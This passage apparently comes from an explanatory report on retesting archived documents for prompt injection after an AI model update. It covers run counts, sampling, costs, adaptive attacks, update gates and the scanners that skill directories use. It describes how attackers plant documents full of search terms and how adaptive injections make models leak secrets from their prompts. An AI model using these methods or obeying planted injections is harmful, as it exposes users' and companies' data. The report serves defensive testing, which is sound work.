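A developer can also make a model's behaviour depend less on its defaults by writing the rules into the system prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 60 requirements for tasks such as travel advice. After an update, compliance with requirements missing from the prompt fell by more than 20 percent in 5.9 percent of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated them. But adding more requirements lowered compliance by up to 19 percent, so a developer can't solve the problem by listing every requirement. The requirements concerned content, style and format, so the result may not apply to resisting injections.

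### How many runs a document needs

If a document is active with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

Pr(at least one active run in n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Document is active in | Caught in 5 runs | Caught in 10 runs | Caught in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of runs | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10% of runs | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% of runs | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| 0.1% of runs | 0.5% | 1% | 26% |

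Five runs are a reasonable test for documents that work often, but they miss nearly all documents that work one time in a hundred.

If none of n runs is active, the same formula gives an upper limit on p. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n when n is large. The limit is about 1 percent for 300 runs and 45 percent for five, so a document that passes five times could still be active in almost half of all readings.

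Checks need repeating because a single run is often unrepresentative. In the jailbreak experiment by Angell and colleagues, which scored responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), most prompts got about the same score on all ten responses. But for about a quarter of prompts, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.75 apart, and for nearly one in five they were 0 and 1. NIST, the American standards institute, also found that testing an attack several times may give more realistic results. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine learning tools, repeating the attacks in NIST's experiments on hijacking agents raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

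The runs also have to vary in the ways that real use varies. If a model always chooses its most probable token, running the same input 300 times may produce the same answer 300 times, which is no better than one run. A tester should vary the user's request and the other documents in the context.

More runs also produce more false alarms. If the judge that scores the runs wrongly reports an attack once in a thousand runs, 300 runs per document will flag 26 percent of harmless documents, or about 2,600 in an archive of 10,000. Someone has to look at the flagged runs before the company removes anything.

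### When a sample is enough

A tester can use a random sample of documents to estimate how often an assistant will misbehave across an archive. If the tester runs 3,000 sampled documents once each on the new model and sees no active runs, the average rate is below about 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Running many documents once gives a better estimate than running a few repeatedly, because documents differ.

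An average of 0.1 percent could mean that every document is active once in a thousand readings, or that ten documents out of 10,000 are active every time. The second case is more likely if an attacker planted the active documents. If the attacker also filled those ten with common search terms, the assistant would retrieve them often, and far more than 0.1 percent of readings would go wrong.

Sampling is much worse for finding individual documents. In the earlier invented example, an upgrade made 20 of 9,900 approved documents newly active. A random sample of 300 would have only a 46 percent chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a sample of about 1,380, and the tester would still have to find the others. A sample can therefore show that a full recheck is necessary, but testers can't use it to approve the documents they didn't sample.

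To sample tests of ordinary software features, *CASPER* (2026) divides test cases into "slices", groups of related cases on which a model should do uniformly well or badly, and prioritises slices according to what has changed. A company could treat invoices from one supplier as a slice and test a few of them. This would work for accidental failures, such as a layout that the new model misreads. It is less reliable against attacks, because a forged invoice can look like the rest of its slice and still contain a different instruction. The old model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to which documents to test, as Sheng and Lu found for programming problems.

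The choice therefore depends mostly on what the agent can do. If it only writes summaries for a person to read, rechecking a sample of the documents is probably enough. If it can send money or private data, every document it reads while it has that power needs to be rechecked after the model changes. A company that can't recheck them all can remove that power while the agent reads them.

### What a full recheck costs

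The best available cost figures are for scanners of agent skills. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of several scanners, using the public prices of the models inside them. The cheapest combination of scanner and model cost $0.0004 per skill and the most expensive cost $0.55. At those rates, scanning 10,000 skills would cost between $4 and about $5,500.

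One of the scanners, skill-vetter, has a coding agent read all of a skill's files and write a security report. An agent reading a document does roughly the same work, so skill-vetter's cost gives a rough estimate of the cost of behavioural runs. The table multiplies the cost per skill for two models.

| Runs on each of 10,000 documents | With Qwen3.6 (open model) | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $5,058 |
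| 5 | $58 | $25,288 |
| 300 | $3,480 | $1,517,250 |

The choice of model affects the cost more than the number of documents does, but the company can't save money by testing on the cheaper model if its product uses the expensive one. One compromise is to run the 200 documents that could do the most damage 300 times each, and the rest five times each. That takes about 110,000 runs and costs about $130 with Qwen3.6 or $56,000 with GPT-5.4.

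These figures leave out the judge, the people who examine flagged runs, and the copies of email accounts or payment systems that the agent needs for a realistic test. Time is a smaller problem. GPT-5.4 took about 70 seconds per skill, so 10,000 runs would take eight days one after another but less than two hours with 100 running at once.

### Old attacks and fresh ones

Running the archive again shows how the new model responds to texts the company already has, but not what an attacker could do with a document written next week. A fixed list of known attacks doesn't show this either if the developer has trained the new model on it. NIST concluded from its experiments that evaluations have to adapt, because testers can find other weaknesses in a new system even after its developer has dealt with the known attacks.

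*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote its injections over hundreds of rounds based on the target's responses. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings, leaked all the secrets in their prompts within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all of its secrets but took longer, so a short test could have made it look safe.

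The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each response before delivery. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on attacks of that kind is below about 0.02 percent, but the rule gives no limit for other kinds.

When a company changes models, it needs to replay the same texts and also run fresh attacks, because neither test can replace the other. The replay shows whether a document that did not work as an attack on the old model now works on the new one. The fresh attacks, preferably developed on several different models, show whether the new model is too easy to attack for the permissions it has.

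### Deciding whether to adopt an update

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies treat a model update like a new version of other software they depend on. The developer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements, and then sorts test prompts by type of risk so that an improvement in one area can't hide a decline in another. A "compatibility gate" compares the results for each type with the contract and blocks the update if any result falls short. In one example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, produce correctly formatted output every time and commit no security violations.

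Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database code stayed mostly stable between versions, while tasks with structured output changed more. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a security test the next day. They suspect an unannounced change to the service, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the failure.

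They don't specify how to set the thresholds or how many runs to use, and these choices make a large difference. With 100 test runs, a gate that requires more than 95 percent would reject a model with a true pass rate of 97 percent about 18 percent of the time and accept one with a true rate of 93 percent about 16 percent of the time. Requiring zero security violations is also weaker than it sounds, because 100 clean runs are consistent with a violation rate of about 3 percent.

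Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

Drift = Pr(old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome)

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Abbas and colleagues recommend measuring drift on the same test cases after each update, and also testing each update on a fresh set. They acknowledge that a change may be an improvement, and that the measure misses changes in an answer's content if the outcome stays the same. For example, an assistant that reports €4,900 instead of €490 would show no drift.

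In the invented archive of 10,000 documents, the upgrade made 20 documents active and 70 inert, so the drift is 90 ÷ 10,000, or 0.9 percent. Only the 20 newly active documents are a problem for the company. It has to count changes in each direction separately to find them.

Randomness adds to the measured drift, just as it can make a document look newly active. A tester can estimate how much it adds by running the old version twice and measuring the drift between the two runs.

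### How skill directories check their contents

Public directories of agent skills face the problem on a large scale, because one skill can reach many agents built on different models. In a campaign discovered in February 2026, attackers distributed hundreds of malicious skills through the directory ClawHub. Yang, Ying and colleagues list the scanners that five directories run on submissions.

| Directory | Scanners |
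|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own rules, NVIDIA's skillspector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard |
| SkillMD | Its own rules, Cisco's skill-scanner, skillspector |
| skills.sh | Services from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket |
| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

SkillsMP, which has no scanner, indexes more than four million skill files. ClawHub's checks include having a language model judge five aspects of each skill, such as whether its instructions stay within its stated purpose and how it uses passwords, according to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026). *Context Matters* (2026) gives the share of skills that directories report as suspicious as 46.8 percent for ClawHub, 23 percent for skills.sh and 6 percent for SkillsDirectory. The differences may come from the skills as well as from the scanners.

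Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Of the scanners in use at a directory, the best was skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, which missed 4.9 percent of the malicious skills and blocked 17.8 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 skills in a directory of 10,000 were malicious, the scanner would block about 95 of them, along with about 1,760 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rules blocked no harmless skills but caught only 7.4 percent of the malicious ones.

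A scanner's verdict also depends on the model inside it. When skill-vetter used GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, the share of harmless skills it blocked rose from 6 to 31 percent. On one set of skills from real directories, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. In 324 of its 412 misses, AI-Infra-Guard identified a threat and then dismissed it. A directory that changes its scanner's model therefore needs to scan its old skills again, even if nobody has edited them.

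ClawHub rescans all active skills every day. When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub sends its hash to the malware service VirusTotal, which returns the stored verdict if it has already analysed the same bundle. Otherwise, a Gemini model reads the skill and summarises what it does. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a "benign" verdict and blocks malicious ones. OpenClaw doesn't specify whether the daily scan has Gemini read each skill again or looks up the stored verdict, and only a new reading would reflect a change in the scanner's model. OpenClaw also warns users that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. Even a new reading by Gemini doesn't test how a user's own agent will behave after installing the skill.

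### What official guidance requires

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under the code, developers and the organisations that run AI systems "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests, log changes to system prompts, and help customers prepare by offering early access and versioned services. An organisation that runs a system shall give it only the permissions it needs on other systems.

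ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard based on the British code, repeats these provisions almost word for word. They mostly concern tests of the model or system, so a company could follow them without testing its approved documents again. One provision does require checks on "data and inputs" when an organisation designs a model, and again when it revises the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The wording does not clearly cover a customer who switches to a supplier's new model.

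The standard also lists the AI security guide from OWASP, a software security non-profit, as a reference for its principles on suppliers and testing. It notes that an organisation running an AI system can become a "provider" under the EU AI Act by changing the system, so an update may alter the organisation's legal role as well as the system's test results.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose officials reviewed each draft of the British code, puts more emphasis on limiting damage. In a December 2025 post on the centre's website, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. The post doesn't discuss retesting after a model change, but it recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do.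 It endorses the rule that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's access, whichever model it runs on.
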